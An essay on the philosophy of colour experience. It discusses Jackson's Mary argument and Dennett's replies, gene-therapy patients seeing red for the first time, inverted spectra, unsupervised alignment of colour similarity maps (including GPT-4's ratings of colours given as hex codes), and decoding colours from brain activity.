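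Defenders of acquaintance will say that the chamber is impossible, because an experience can't differ from the way it seems. A dualist can simply assert that experience is like this. A physicalist has more to explain, namely how being in a brain state could guarantee knowing about it when any signal between parts of the brain can fail. Shabasson, an illusionist, thinks nobody can make sense of this guarantee and concludes that no such experiences exist.

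Churchland also objected that Jackson's argument proves too much. Suppose a dualist gives Mary black-and-white lectures on nonphysical qualia and the laws that govern them. She would still learn something when she saw a tomato, so by the same reasoning dualism would be false too. Jackson replied that such lectures could never tell her everything about qualia, whereas physics can be learned without seeing colour. That is a good defence of dualism, but it shows how heavily the argument relies on the assumption that lectures could teach everything physical. A physicalist might say that a taste is a physical state and that part of what there is to know about it can be known only by being in that state. Jackson would answer that this view abandons physicalism as he defined it.

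### The blue banana

Dennett thought that Mary might not learn anything. In *Qualia Disqualified*, he complains that people who find Jackson's conclusion obvious haven't imagined someone with all the facts, as the story asks. They picture someone who knows a great deal, perhaps everything scientists know today. He compares this to being told that a woman owns everything in the world and picturing someone very rich.

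Dennett gives the story a different ending. Mary's captors try to trick her by making the first coloured thing she sees a bright blue banana. She takes one look and tells them that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She explains that she had already written down exactly what effect each colour would have on her nervous system and what thoughts it would lead her to have, so she recognised blue by its effect on her and wasn't surprised. Dennett claims only that the usual ending doesn't prove that Mary learns something, not that his own ending proves she learns nothing.

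The trick works less well as a reply when we try it on Ida. We give her a fruit that looks like a peach but tastes of lemon. Her mouth waters and her face puckers, as she knew lemon would make them do, and she announces that it is lemon. But she had to take a bite first. This shows that she can identify the taste once she has it, which a person could do without having known beforehand what it was like.

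Dennett answers that puckering is only one reaction, and Mary knows them all. He argues that if she can learn even a little about a colour from one telling reaction, she can use the rest to get complete knowledge of it before she sees it. That follows if the look of blue consists of such reactions, as he believes. Someone who thinks it doesn't will expect Mary to have a perfect list of reactions and still not know how blue looks. So the banana is more useful as a warning against trusting our first impression of Mary than as an argument for Dennett's view.

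In a later essay, *What RoboMary Knows*, Dennett tried to explain how Mary might know what seeing colour is like before she sees it. RoboMary is a robot of a standard colour-seeing model, but with black-and-white cameras. In the harder version of the story, someone has locked her colour system, so she builds a model of herself and calculates what state seeing a ripe tomato in colour would leave it in. She then adjusts herself until she is in the same state. When her colour cameras arrive, she learns nothing new.

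Jackson later accepted something close to this. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says it was always a mistake to claim that people must have seen red to know what seeing it is like, because a false memory trace would be enough. If that is right, a surgeon with all the facts could give Ida a false memory of eating a peach, and she would know the taste before ever tasting one.

But RoboMary would be using her knowledge as instructions for changing herself, not deducing how red looks. Similarly, if you followed a medical textbook's instructions for giving yourself a headache, you would learn how that headache feels by having it, not by reading the textbook. The two methods differ even if, as Dennett could say, all learning changes the learner and a robot has no reason to prefer one method to another. RoboMary could just as easily have installed a false memory of how red looks, and she couldn't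 tell from being in the state whether she had picked the right one. She would have to rely on her calculations, and therefore on the claim that a robot in this state knows how red looks, which Dennett's critics dispute.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up dualism years after his papers on Mary. "I have capitulated," he writes in *Mind and Illusion*. By then he was interested in where arguments like his own go wrong.

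When Frank Jackson was a dualist, he was also an epiphenomenalist, so he held that the qualities Mary discovers have no physical effects. In 1982 he defended this view with a comparison to newspapers. A report in one paper can be good evidence that another paper carries a similar report, even though neither report causes the other. In *Postscript on Qualia* he rejected the comparison. He argued that we can trust the inference about newspapers only because we know how papers respond to events, and we know that because papers have effects on us. Qualia without effects couldn't give us that knowledge. He also argued that our opinions shouldn't go beyond what we need to explain how we came to have them. On his account, what Mary comes to believe about red has purely physical causes, so it shouldn't lead her to believe in anything nonphysical. He told The Philosophers' Magazine that his old defence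 of epiphenomenalism had been "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

This is good evidence against epiphenomenalism but not against the knowledge argument itself, because interactionists and Russellian monists can accept that argument and still hold that tastes have effects. Jackson recognized this and went on to look for the mistake in the knowledge argument.

Jackson rejects the popular view that the physical facts fix how red looks even though nobody could deduce it from them. If we know enough about the molecules of a substance, we can work out whether it is a liquid, and he thinks a physicalist has to say that the look of red is deducible in the same way. So he needs to explain why it doesn't seem deducible. He points out that people usually learn about relations and functions slowly. To find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, you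 have to gather a lot of information and put it together, whereas you can see at a glance that something is round. Jackson suggests that experience is an exception because it gives us complicated information about relations at a glance. We therefore mistake it for information about a simple quality in the thing itself. Since physicists describe no such quality, it seems to be nonphysical.

He is less certain what the information is. He told the magazine that on some days he thinks colour is an illusion, and on others he thinks that when something looks red, we represent it as strikingly like blood, strikingly unlike the sky, and good at catching the eye.

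This might explain why a relational fact would *seem* simple. It is less convincing about Mary, who already knew in her room that tomatoes resemble blood and catch people's eyes. If the look of red is no more than that, she already knew how red looked, which most people who hear the story can't believe. The interviewer wasn't persuaded either. Jackson, like the structuralists, would also have trouble picking out a single colour by its similarities alone.

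### People who began to see red

About one person in 30,000 has *achromatopsia*, a condition in which the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to colour, don't work from birth, leaving them able to see only shades of grey. The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby was one of them. He wrote that a thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour had not helped him to understand what colours really are. This is what Jackson would predict for Mary in her room. But Nordby knew only what scientists knew in the twentieth century, and he never saw colour, so he couldn't compare the experience with what he had learned about it.

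Gene therapy has since given a few people with the condition some working cones. McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four patients, three adults and a seven-year-old, who had received a healthy copy of their faulty gene in one eye. Standard tests found no colour vision, but the patients kept saying that red things on dark backgrounds looked different. According to DeMarco's *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*, one of them sent McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers, said that it looked as if it was glowing, and asked what colour it was.

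McKyton and colleagues then designed more sensitive tests. In one, patients looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of various brightnesses, so that brightness alone wouldn't give it away. They couldn't find it with the untreated eye. With the treated eye, two of the four patients could find only a red stripe, one could find red and yellow, and one could find red, yellow and cyan. In another test, they looked for a red circle among grey ones. People with normal vision spot it at once however many grey circles there are. The patients were slow, and took longer when there were more circles.

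ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* quotes the adults' descriptions of red. They often admitted that they had "no appropriate words to describe it". When pressed, they said that it glowed differently, shone, or lay on a different plane from its background. Their results were much the same a year later.

These patients had heard people talk about red all their lives, yet one still had to ask what colour the flowers were. That counts against the idea that everyday knowledge of colours would let someone recognise red at first sight. It doesn't count against Dennett, who agrees that any realistic Mary would learn something. The patients also may not have learned what red looks like to other people, since most people wouldn't describe red as glowing or as floating in front of its background. McKyton doesn't yet know whether the patients can tell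 one colour from another.

In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson assumes that Mary's colour vision works normally after years without use. Results from the adult patients suggest that this is a big assumption. *Cortical visual mapping following ocular gene augmentation therapy for achromatopsia* (2021) found no activity in the colour areas of patients' brains before treatment or up to a year afterwards. Perhaps too few cones had recovered, or perhaps an adult brain can't do much with signals it has never received. A real Mary might therefore see very little that was new when she stepped outside, although philosophers can stipulate that her brain is ready for colour.

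Children may do better. Farahbakhsh, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, tested four patients aged 10 to 15 before treatment and 6 to 14 months after. The test patterns used pairs of colours that affect the rods, the eye's other light-sensitive cells, equally, so patients could tell them apart only if their cones were working. Two of the four children developed new signals in the visual cortex and became much better at detecting the patterns. Their results came to resemble those of 28 people with normal sight, while nine untreated patients showed nothing similar. Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy*, report that most of seven patients treated between the ages of 8 and 16 could use their new cone signals to detect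 things they previously couldn't see. Two of them took detailed tests of colour vision, and they differed in both what they recovered and what they experienced. Results also vary a good deal between trials. In one trial described in *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, only six of 23 participants showed a positive response in colour vision.

Showing that someone can detect a colour doesn't show how it looks to them. After researchers gave colour-blind monkeys a missing pigment, the monkeys could discriminate colours as well as animals born with it. But *Plasticity in perception* notes that nobody knows how this changed their experience of colour, if it did. *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* argues that a treated monkey might learn to tell red discs from green ones by comparing the view from treated and untreated parts of its eye. Human patients can say what they notice, so the remark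 about glowing flowers is better evidence of a new kind of experience than a correct answer about a stripe.

### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen anything know much more about colour than Locke's blind man, who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked people who had been blind from an early age to judge how similar colours were from their names alone. A map of their answers resembled the colour wheel. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found in 1992 that people with red-green colour blindness also produced a nearly normal colour wheel when they judged names alone, although they confused the same colours when they saw them.

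Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked in 2021 whether blind people also understand what colours are for. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in the same way. Both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and both could explain why. They also made similar judgments about objects the researchers had invented.

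So people can learn from talk alone how colours are related and why things have the colours they do, and language models have learned some of this from text. The studies rule out the idea that only someone who has seen colours could know that orange is closer to red than to blue. Jackson had allowed for this when he said that lectures could teach Mary that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white differs from black.

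The results are a problem for the view that knowing how red looks is just knowing its place among the colours. Marmor's participants knew roughly where red belongs, but few people would say they knew roughly how it looks. A structuralist can fairly reply that a map of a dozen or so names is very coarse compared with the millions of shades sighted people can distinguish. A better reply is that having a structure in one's visual system is different from knowing about it. On that view, a blind person with a perfect map would still not know how red looks, and structuralism would give Mary no way to work it out in her room.

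### Why no real case is Mary's

Nordby, McKyton's patients and Marmor's participants all lacked most of the physical facts, so their cases can't show whether knowing the rest would have made a difference. No future patient will know all the facts either. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *There's Something About Mary* points out that nobody could know every physical fact, since one fact about our world is presumably that no such person exists. Jackson's 1986 version requires knowing only the facts about other people, but those are still far more than anyone could remember.

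Even if someone could run the experiment, it might not settle much. Suppose Ida bites into her peach and says "so *that's* what it's like". Dualists expect her to say this, as do Lewis, Conee and the physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts. They disagree only about what she has gained. Dennett, by contrast, would have to explain why she said it. If she said instead that the peach tasted exactly as she had worked out, this would count against most of the other views, though their defenders would first want to check that she hadn't altered her own brain.

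## Could two people share every similarity judgment and still differ in experience?

Ida assumes that her first peach tastes to her the way peaches taste to everyone else. Philosophers who question this kind of assumption have mostly discussed colours. Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. Both men would have learned the word "blue" from things like violets, so they would use it for the same flowers and neither would notice the difference. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes the usual modern version, in which a tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Philosophers call this an *inverted spectrum*.

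### What an inversion would refute

Suppose Ana and Ben stop at the same traffic lights, pick out the same tomatoes as ripe, and agree about how similar any two colours are. If tomatoes could still look different to Ana than to Ben, the same functional description would fit them both, so it would leave out how tomatoes look to each of them. Relational structuralism, which holds that a quality is nothing more than its place among other qualities, would also be false, because the two looks would differ despite having the same place among each person's colours.

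This argument only requires that the inversion be possible. Such an inversion wouldn't refute physicalism, because Ana's and Ben's brains might do the same job with different mechanisms, as Tye's two computers did. Refuting physicalism would require an inversion between physically identical people, which raises the same dispute as zombies do.

In 1982 Sydney Shoemaker argued that a difference in experience can make sense even if it never shows up in anything people say or do. He started with a single person. Suppose Ben wakes up and complains that grass now looks the way tomatoes looked yesterday. We would understand the complaint, and his hesitation at traffic lights would support it. If Ben's colours have switched, they can't have matched Ana's both before and after. At one of those times he and Ana saw colours differently, and he could have differed from her since birth. Dennett would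 object that Ben's memory of yesterday might have changed instead, as with the coffee tasters. Shoemaker remained a functionalist of a sort, holding that a functional description can define how alike two experiences are, but not which quality each one has.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer argued in 1999 that behavioural experiments can reveal how a person's experiences are related, but not what those experiences are like. He also considered which swaps of colour experience would be hardest to detect. Unless black and white also changed places, people would soon notice a swap of yellow and blue, because yellow looks light and blue looks dark. A swap of red and green seemed harder to detect.

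### Why some maps can't be reshuffled

Functionalists and structuralists often reply that the colour map is too lopsided for any swap to go unnoticed. The lopsidedness matters because a symmetrical map would allow such a swap. For example, if red, yellow, green and blue sat at equal distances around a circle, in that order, each colour would be 1 unit from its two neighbours and about 1.4 units from the colour opposite, and swapping red with green would leave all these distances unchanged.

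There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the four places. To count those that keep every distance the same, start with red, which can go in any of the four places. Green must then go opposite red. Yellow can take either of the two places left, and blue takes the last one:

> 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8

One of the eight leaves every name in place. Another swaps red and green but keeps yellow and blue the same, so a person with this inversion would give exactly the usual similarity judgments.

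Now suppose that all six distances are different:

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Green | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Only the original labelling keeps all these distances:

1. Red and yellow are the only pair 4 units apart, so this pair must stay a pair.
2. Red and green are the only pair 9 units apart, so this pair must also stay a pair.
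3. Red is the only colour in both pairs, so it can't move.
4. Yellow and green therefore stay put too, and blue has nowhere else to go.

If Ben's red and green were swapped, he would rate a tomato and a lemon as 6 units apart where Ana rates them as 4, and a psychologist could detect the swap by comparing their ratings.

People's real colour maps do seem to be uneven. In *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding*, Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues (2026) showed people patterns that varied in hue by a fixed angle in a colour space based on the eye's cones. The same angle had a stronger effect around yellow than around blue, both in a matching task and in electrical signals from the back of the head.

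Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, studied nine vivid hues that another team had spaced evenly around a standard colour wheel. If experience had the shape of that wheel, nobody could tell from the distances between hues how far someone's colours had rotated. Adding more evenly spaced hues wouldn't help, because a ring of 72 is as symmetrical as a ring of six, but adding paler and darker colours would. However, people's similarity judgments of the nine hues didn't form a symmetrical ring. On a measure where zero means that a relabelling changes nothing, rotating the colours scored 0.003 on the wheel and 0.26 on people's judgments. With a long enough search, a computer matched all nine colours correctly from the judgments alone.

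So the asymmetry reply rules out an exact reshuffling of those nine colours, but not replacing them all with new ones. Take the notes C, D and G. C and D are 2 semitones apart, D and G are 5, and C and G are 7. Because these gaps all differ, you can't rearrange the three notes and keep every gap. But you can raise all three by a semitone, which keeps every gap and leaves none of the original notes. Similarly, Ben's colours might be related exactly as Ana's are, even though every one of them is a quality she has never experienced and couldn't imagine.

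No similarity judgment could reveal such a replacement. Scientists usually assume that it doesn't occur. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, for example, follows the usual practice in colour science and assumes that a large class of people have the same set of possible colour experiences as a chosen "standard observer".

A relational structuralist will say that the comparison with notes is misleading. C and C sharp differ because each has its own place among all the notes we can hear, but Ben's supposed new colours have exactly the same places as Ana's, so nothing could make them different colours. This reply is consistent, but it follows from structuralism and doesn't support it. Equally, anyone who finds the replacement conceivable already thinks that qualities are more than places. The asymmetry reply therefore protects structuralism from Locke's version of the argument but doesn't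 settle the dispute over the more radical one.

### Matching colours without their names

The asymmetries also have to be large enough to stand out from the noise in people's judgments. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and their collaborators tested this for a much larger set of colours. Earlier researchers comparing two people's colour maps usually assumed that one person's red corresponds to the other's. Oizumi said in a University of Tokyo press release that we need to separate people's experiences of colours from the labels they use for them.

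Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, collected judgments online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. Participants rated how different two colours looked, from 0 to 7, for pairs drawn from a set of 93. Nobody judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs (counting each colour with itself). That is too few to map how similar the colours look to one person, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time.

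They compared two such groups, with nobody in both, by a method called *unsupervised alignment*:

1. Estimate a map of the 93 colours for each group and measure all the distances in it.
2. Remove the names of the colours.
3. Search for the way of pairing the points that makes the two sets of distances agree best.
4. Put the names back and count how many colours ended up paired with themselves.

The four colours in the table show how the third step works. Suppose two groups have exactly those distances. If we pair each colour with itself, the mismatch is zero. If we pair one group's red with the other's yellow and vice versa, the two distances to green are each off by 3 and the two distances to blue by 1. We square the errors and add them up:

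> 3² + 3² + 1² + 1² = 20

The computer prefers the pairing with the lower total. With four colours it could try all 24 pairings, but 93 colours have more than 10¹⁴⁴. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran the search 200 times with different settings and starting points, and kept the best result. The method also gives each colour several possible partners with different probabilities, so they could check whether the correct partner came first or at least in the top five. They repeated everything with 20 random pairs of groups. On average, the correct colour came up this often:

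| Groups compared | First choice | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Most of the misses behind the 51% first-choice rate are near misses. When Xu and Kanan reanalysed the 93 colours, the computer always swapped at least one pair of near-identical shades, but with a long search it rarely put a colour far from where it belonged. None of the long searches made a large-scale error, such as exchanging the reds and the greens.

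A cruder comparison would have missed the failure to align the maps of the typical and colour-blind groups. In one example, the distances between colours on the two maps had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the maps were broadly alike. But greens and reds lie close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one, and this was probably enough to prevent the alignment.

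Sighted people may rate colours partly by what they have learned about them, since people who have been blind from an early age can produce a rough colour wheel from names alone. Kawakita and colleagues admit that judgments may contain such information. But colour-blind people hear the same talk about colours as everyone else, and their ratings still differed in the way their eyesight would suggest. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes similar evidence from a study in which colour similarities were consistent across ages, although children's understanding and use of colour names change a good deal as they grow up. The researchers want to repeat the study with more colours and with children from more varied cultures.

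### From groups to individuals

The experiment compared groups, so it doesn't show whether two individuals such as Ana and Ben have the same colour map. The researchers drew both groups of typical viewers at random from the same pool. If half of that pool had one map and half had another, each group of 128 would contain roughly equal numbers of both kinds, and the two averages would still match. The results do show that typical viewers have a stable average map, lopsided enough for a computer to match most colours at least roughly without their names. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 judgments from each person to compare individuals, and they plan to collect them.

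There is good evidence that people differ in their similarity judgments. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers (2025) asked people to compare 58 colours three at a time and made a separate similarity map for each person. A person's own map predicted their remaining answers better than other people's maps did, so the differences weren't just noise. The maps fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and one in which the colours shaded into each other more continuously.

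People also disagree about which green is pure, meaning neither bluish nor yellowish. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* reports that people with normal colour vision choose wavelengths anywhere from 490 to 555 nanometres. Some people see pure blue at one end of this range, and some see pure yellow at the other. In a study of 50 people that Ned Block discusses, only 15 chose 503 nanometres, the most popular choice.

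Such differences are often stable. *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* found that people varied widely in which hues they judged warmest, but each person chose nearly the same hue whether the colours were lighter or darker. Nobody knows exactly why people differ. Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues (2025) write in *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming* that it is uncertain how strongly differences in which red looks pure are correlated with differences in what people call red.

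Unlike Ben, these people say different things about the same colours, so a functionalist can say they are in different functional states and expect their experiences to differ. The disagreement about green is a bigger problem for representationalists. If one light looks pure green to you and slightly bluish to me, and we both have healthy eyes, a representationalist has to say that one of us is wrong about the light or that it is both colours at once.

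Individual differences also strengthen Allen's objection. News coverage had described the research by Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues as the strongest evidence yet that people have the same experiences of colour. According to the summary of his article, Allen objects that a difference in one place changes the relationships throughout a structure, so if you see red differently from me, you also see every other colour differently, even if our colours have the same underlying structure.

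This is a serious problem for relational structuralists such as Lyre, who accept this kind of holism. Since real people's maps differ at least slightly, it would follow that no two people have ever seen exactly the same colour. A structuralist could accept that and say that experiences can be more or less alike, as two people's accents can. That seems reasonable to me, but it changes the question from whether your red is my red to how similar they are. The objection does less damage to the experiment itself, because Kawakita and colleagues say that matching structures are necessary for two people to have the same experiences but may not be sufficient. Similarly, the neuroscientist Andreas Bartels says in *Science News*' "Your red is my red, at least to our brains" that shared brain responses to colours can't tell us how it feels to see red.

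### A match from colour codes

The best illustration of why a match may not be enough comes from a language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. In an earlier paper, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, gave the same 93 colours to two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received no pictures. Each colour was a *hex code*, six characters that tell a screen how much red, green and blue light to mix. The models rated every pair, and the researchers aligned the ratings with the average judgments of the 426 typical viewers:

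| Compared with typical viewers | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.8% |
| RGB, distances between the amounts of red, green and blue | 5.4% |
| LAB, a colour space designed to follow human vision | 4.3% |
| Chance | 1.1% |

The RGB distances hardly aligned with people's judgments, so GPT-4 can't have been doing only the obvious arithmetic on the codes. Converting the codes to LAB wouldn't have worked either. The result also doesn't mean GPT-4 resembled people more than people resemble one another, because the 51% for typical viewers came from groups of 128, and an average over 426 people contains less noise.

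Those models are now several generations old, and later studies have addressed different questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined the internal activity of six smaller models as they processed descriptions such as "dark green" in several languages. They compared the distances between these internal states with distances in LAB. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores ran from 0 to about 0.2. They were highest in the early or middle stages of processing and fell towards the output. The internal states for different languages matched one another much better, with scores of up to about 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models trained on text learn how people talk about colours more than how colours look.

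This doesn't contradict the result for GPT-4. Human ratings didn't align with LAB either, and a model's ratings can follow human judgments even if its internal states have a different shape. But it does mean matching ratings are poor evidence about internal states.

Image-processing models match human similarity judgments to varying degrees. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space (2025)* reports that similarity ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, recovered several of the dimensions along which people compare 360 photographs of rocks. The correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.80 for hue. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, describe a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, came closest to human judgments of colour similarity. They also tested eleven image models against a survey of how 2,496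 people sort colours into overlapping categories. In those tests, models trained to fill in missing parts of pictures did best, and CLIP did worse. Which model best matches human colour judgments therefore depends on what researchers measure. The choice of colours also affects whether two sets of responses can be aligned at all. Xu and Kanan split the internal units of image models into two halves and tried to match one half's responses with the other's without using labels. When they replaced nine evenly spaced hues with a better-chosen nine, serious failures fell from 75% to 2%.

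GPT-4 has no eyes and rated the colours from codes alone, and the main views of experience interpret its ratings differently. Chalmers, a dualist, holds that an abstract pattern of distances could exist without any experience, and dualists can treat GPT-4's reproduction of the pattern as an example. On this view, whether GPT-4 also had experiences would depend on the laws that connect physical systems with experience, which colour ratings don't reveal. Physicalists who identify the look of red with a particular brain state can set the ratings aside, since a computer has no such state. If they allow a broader kind of state that silicon could share, they face Levine's problem about the aliens with valves.

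Functionalists would say that rating pairs of colours is a tiny part of what seeing red does for a person. Seeing red is also caused by light, draws attention, guides the hand to ripe fruit and leaves memories of what was where. GPT-4 did none of this with its colour codes, so it didn't satisfy a functional definition of seeing red. The match would interest functionalists more if it came from a robot that used colours in all the ways people do. Illusionists would ask whether the system represents itself as having simple, indescribable qualities, and the ratings don't show this either. Supporters of IIT would ignore the ratings and examine the causal structure of the computer's chips.

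GPT-4 had not seen any of the 93 shades, but it produced a map of them close to that of sighted people. This match is most awkward for relational structuralists, who could once say that blind people don't know how red looks because their map of colours is too coarse. If having such a map were enough to know how red looks, GPT-4 would have known it. Kawakita and colleagues reject that kind of inference and say they don't claim language models are conscious.

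Lyre can explain why the map isn't enough, because he thinks something besides structure must make a state conscious. But suppose a system had that further ingredient, and its internal states, not just its ratings, had the structure of our colours. Lyre's view seems to imply that the system would see scarlet just as we do, even if it had only ever received text. Structuralists can avoid this implication by agreeing with Paßler and Doerig that it matters where the signals come from and what the rest of the system does with them. They would then have to admit that two systems could share every similarity judgment and still differ in experience.

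## How finely can experiences be matched to states of the brain?

GPT-4 matched people's colour ratings without having eyes, so agreement about similarity is poor evidence that a system sees anything. Neuroscientists can examine the brain instead, and they have found activity that goes with particular colours, smells and tastes. What such a match tells us about the experience depends on what the researchers managed to do with it. There are four grades of success:

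- Correlation: in a given person, one kind of brain activity regularly goes with one kind of experience.
- Prediction: a rule that researchers learned from some people also works for someone new.
- Control: researchers change the activity, and the experience changes as they expected.
- Deduction: someone who knows the mechanism can work out what the experience is like without having had it.

Better scanners would help with correlation and prediction, and better ways of stimulating nerve cells with control. It is much less clear what would help with deduction, because even a program that identified every colour correctly would give us only labels.

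### Reading colours from other people's brains

A *decoder* is a program that identifies what someone is seeing from their brain activity. Researchers record a person's brain activity many times while the person looks at, say, red and green. They train the decoder to match patterns of activity to colours, then test it on recordings that weren't used in training. If it does better than chance, the activity carries some information about the colour.

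For years, colour decoders worked only on the brain that had supplied their training data. Brains differ in their folds and fine layout, so it isn't obvious which point in one brain corresponds to which point in another. In 2025 Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels found a way round this (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*). They scanned 15 adults using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The participants first watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their view. The scans showed which parts of each person's visual cortex responded to which parts of the scene, and the researchers used these responses to line up the 15 brains.

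The participants then watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. The researchers trained a decoder on the brain responses of all but one participant, then used it to predict what the remaining person was seeing. It identified both colour and brightness better than chance, although the researchers had used no colours to line up the brains.

This worked because colours excite the visual areas unevenly, and the unevenness is similar from person to person. According to Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?*, the parts of one area that deal with the centre of the view responded more to yellow, and the parts that deal with the edges responded more to red. Some invented numbers show how a decoder can use this:

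| | Response at the centre | Response at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Other people seeing red | 2 | 5 |
| Other people seeing yellow | 5 | 2 |
| New person | 4 | 3 |

To compare the new person with the others, we square the differences and add them up:

> Red: (4 − 2)² + (3 − 5)² = 8
>
> Yellow: (4 − 5)² + (3 − 2)² = 2

The new person's response is closer to the one for yellow, so the program answers "yellow". The program would work just as well if the researchers had labelled the colours A and B.

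Bannert and Bartels used many more measurements and a more elaborate method. They also predicted which colour each small block of a new person's brain would respond to most strongly. These predictions were more accurate than chance in V1 and V2, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, and in two later visual areas, hV4 and LO1.

The experiment therefore predicted which colour a person was seeing, at least for three colours and 15 people. University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) concludes that brains represent colours far more uniformly than researchers had thought. But the decoder needed only something that varied reliably with the colour, and the pattern it relied on probably isn't what makes red look red. A small red dot looks red when you stare straight at it, so the look of red can't depend on a stronger response at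 the edges of the brain's map of the visual field.

In the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (2025), Bannert says that the researchers can't tell whether a colour gives different people an identical experience. He told Dolan that the relation between brain processes and visual experience "may still differ wildly across people".

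Suppose Ana's and Ben's brains responded to red in exactly the same way, down to the last neuron. A physicalist would have to say that red looked the same to both of them, and so would a dualist like Chalmers, who expects the laws connecting brains with experiences to be as general as the laws of physics. Their reds could differ only if those laws linked identical brains to different experiences, and few philosophers believe that. Bannert's caution is still reasonable, because scans show only a rough likeness between brains. That likeness is some evidence that Ana and Ben see similar reds, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much of the relevant activity the scans picked up.

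Brain scans often pick up very little. *Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory for colored objects* reports pilot studies in which people looked at everyday objects in various colours and then held them in memory. Decoders could reliably identify the colour only from the brain's specialised colour areas, and only while people were looking at the objects. A decoder's failure doesn't show that the participants forgot the colours once the objects disappeared, because the brain may still contain the information in a form too fine for the scanner to detect.

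### Patches too small for a scanner

Each measurement in an fMRI scan covers millimetres of tissue, but some groups of neurons that prefer a particular hue are much smaller. In *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2022) exposed part of the visual cortex in three macaque monkeys and lit it with red light. Active tissue uses oxygen and darkens slightly, so a camera can record which patches are responding. A screen in front of the monkeys showed stripes in eight hues, spaced evenly around a colour circle based on the eye's cones.

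Patches that responded most to a particular hue averaged 0.08 mm across in V1 and about 0.2 mm in V2 and V4. In V2 and V4, patches for similar hues generally lay next to each other, in a line or ring that followed the order of the colour circle. A decoder choosing among the eight hues beat chance (12.5%) in all three areas and did better with signals from V4 than from V1 in every monkey. These maps are still coarse. *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex* (Chatterjee, Ohki and Reid, 2021) used a microscope technique that shows individual neurons and found that the colour-sensitive clusters in V1 contain smaller groups, each with its own pattern of responses.

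Du and colleagues found a ring of hues in the cortex of monkeys, the kind of layout a structuralist would hope for. The monkeys were under anaesthetic during the recordings, so they presumably saw nothing. The recordings therefore show a correlation between brain activity and the colour on the screen, which is weaker than a correlation with how the colour looks. Lyre could answer that the layout determines which colour a conscious creature sees, and that the anaesthetic had switched off whatever makes a state conscious. That is consistent with the result, but it also means that a decoder can work when there is no experience to detect.

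Structuralists also have to say which part of the brain has the structure that matters. In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) took the method that Kawakita and colleagues had used on colour ratings and applied it to brain recordings. The recordings came from mice looking at 118 natural scenes, and the researchers pooled the animals into two groups. For each brain area, a computer then matched the scenes across the groups using only the differences between responses.

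In the mouse's equivalent of V1, the computer matched 94% of the scenes correctly, against 0.85% by chance. In the other visual areas of the cortex, average accuracy ranged from 47% to 100%. The method failed in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Takeda and colleagues report that the same visual areas also align well between people.

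When they compared V1 in one group with a different area in the other, however, only 0–3% of the scenes matched. Two scenes that produce similar responses in V1 may produce different ones a few millimetres away. A scene therefore has a different place in each area's structure, and a structuralist who equates the look of a scene with its place in a structure needs a reason to choose one area. The structuralist could choose the area that best fits people's similarity judgments, but then the argument would rest on those judgments, and the brain data would add little to it.

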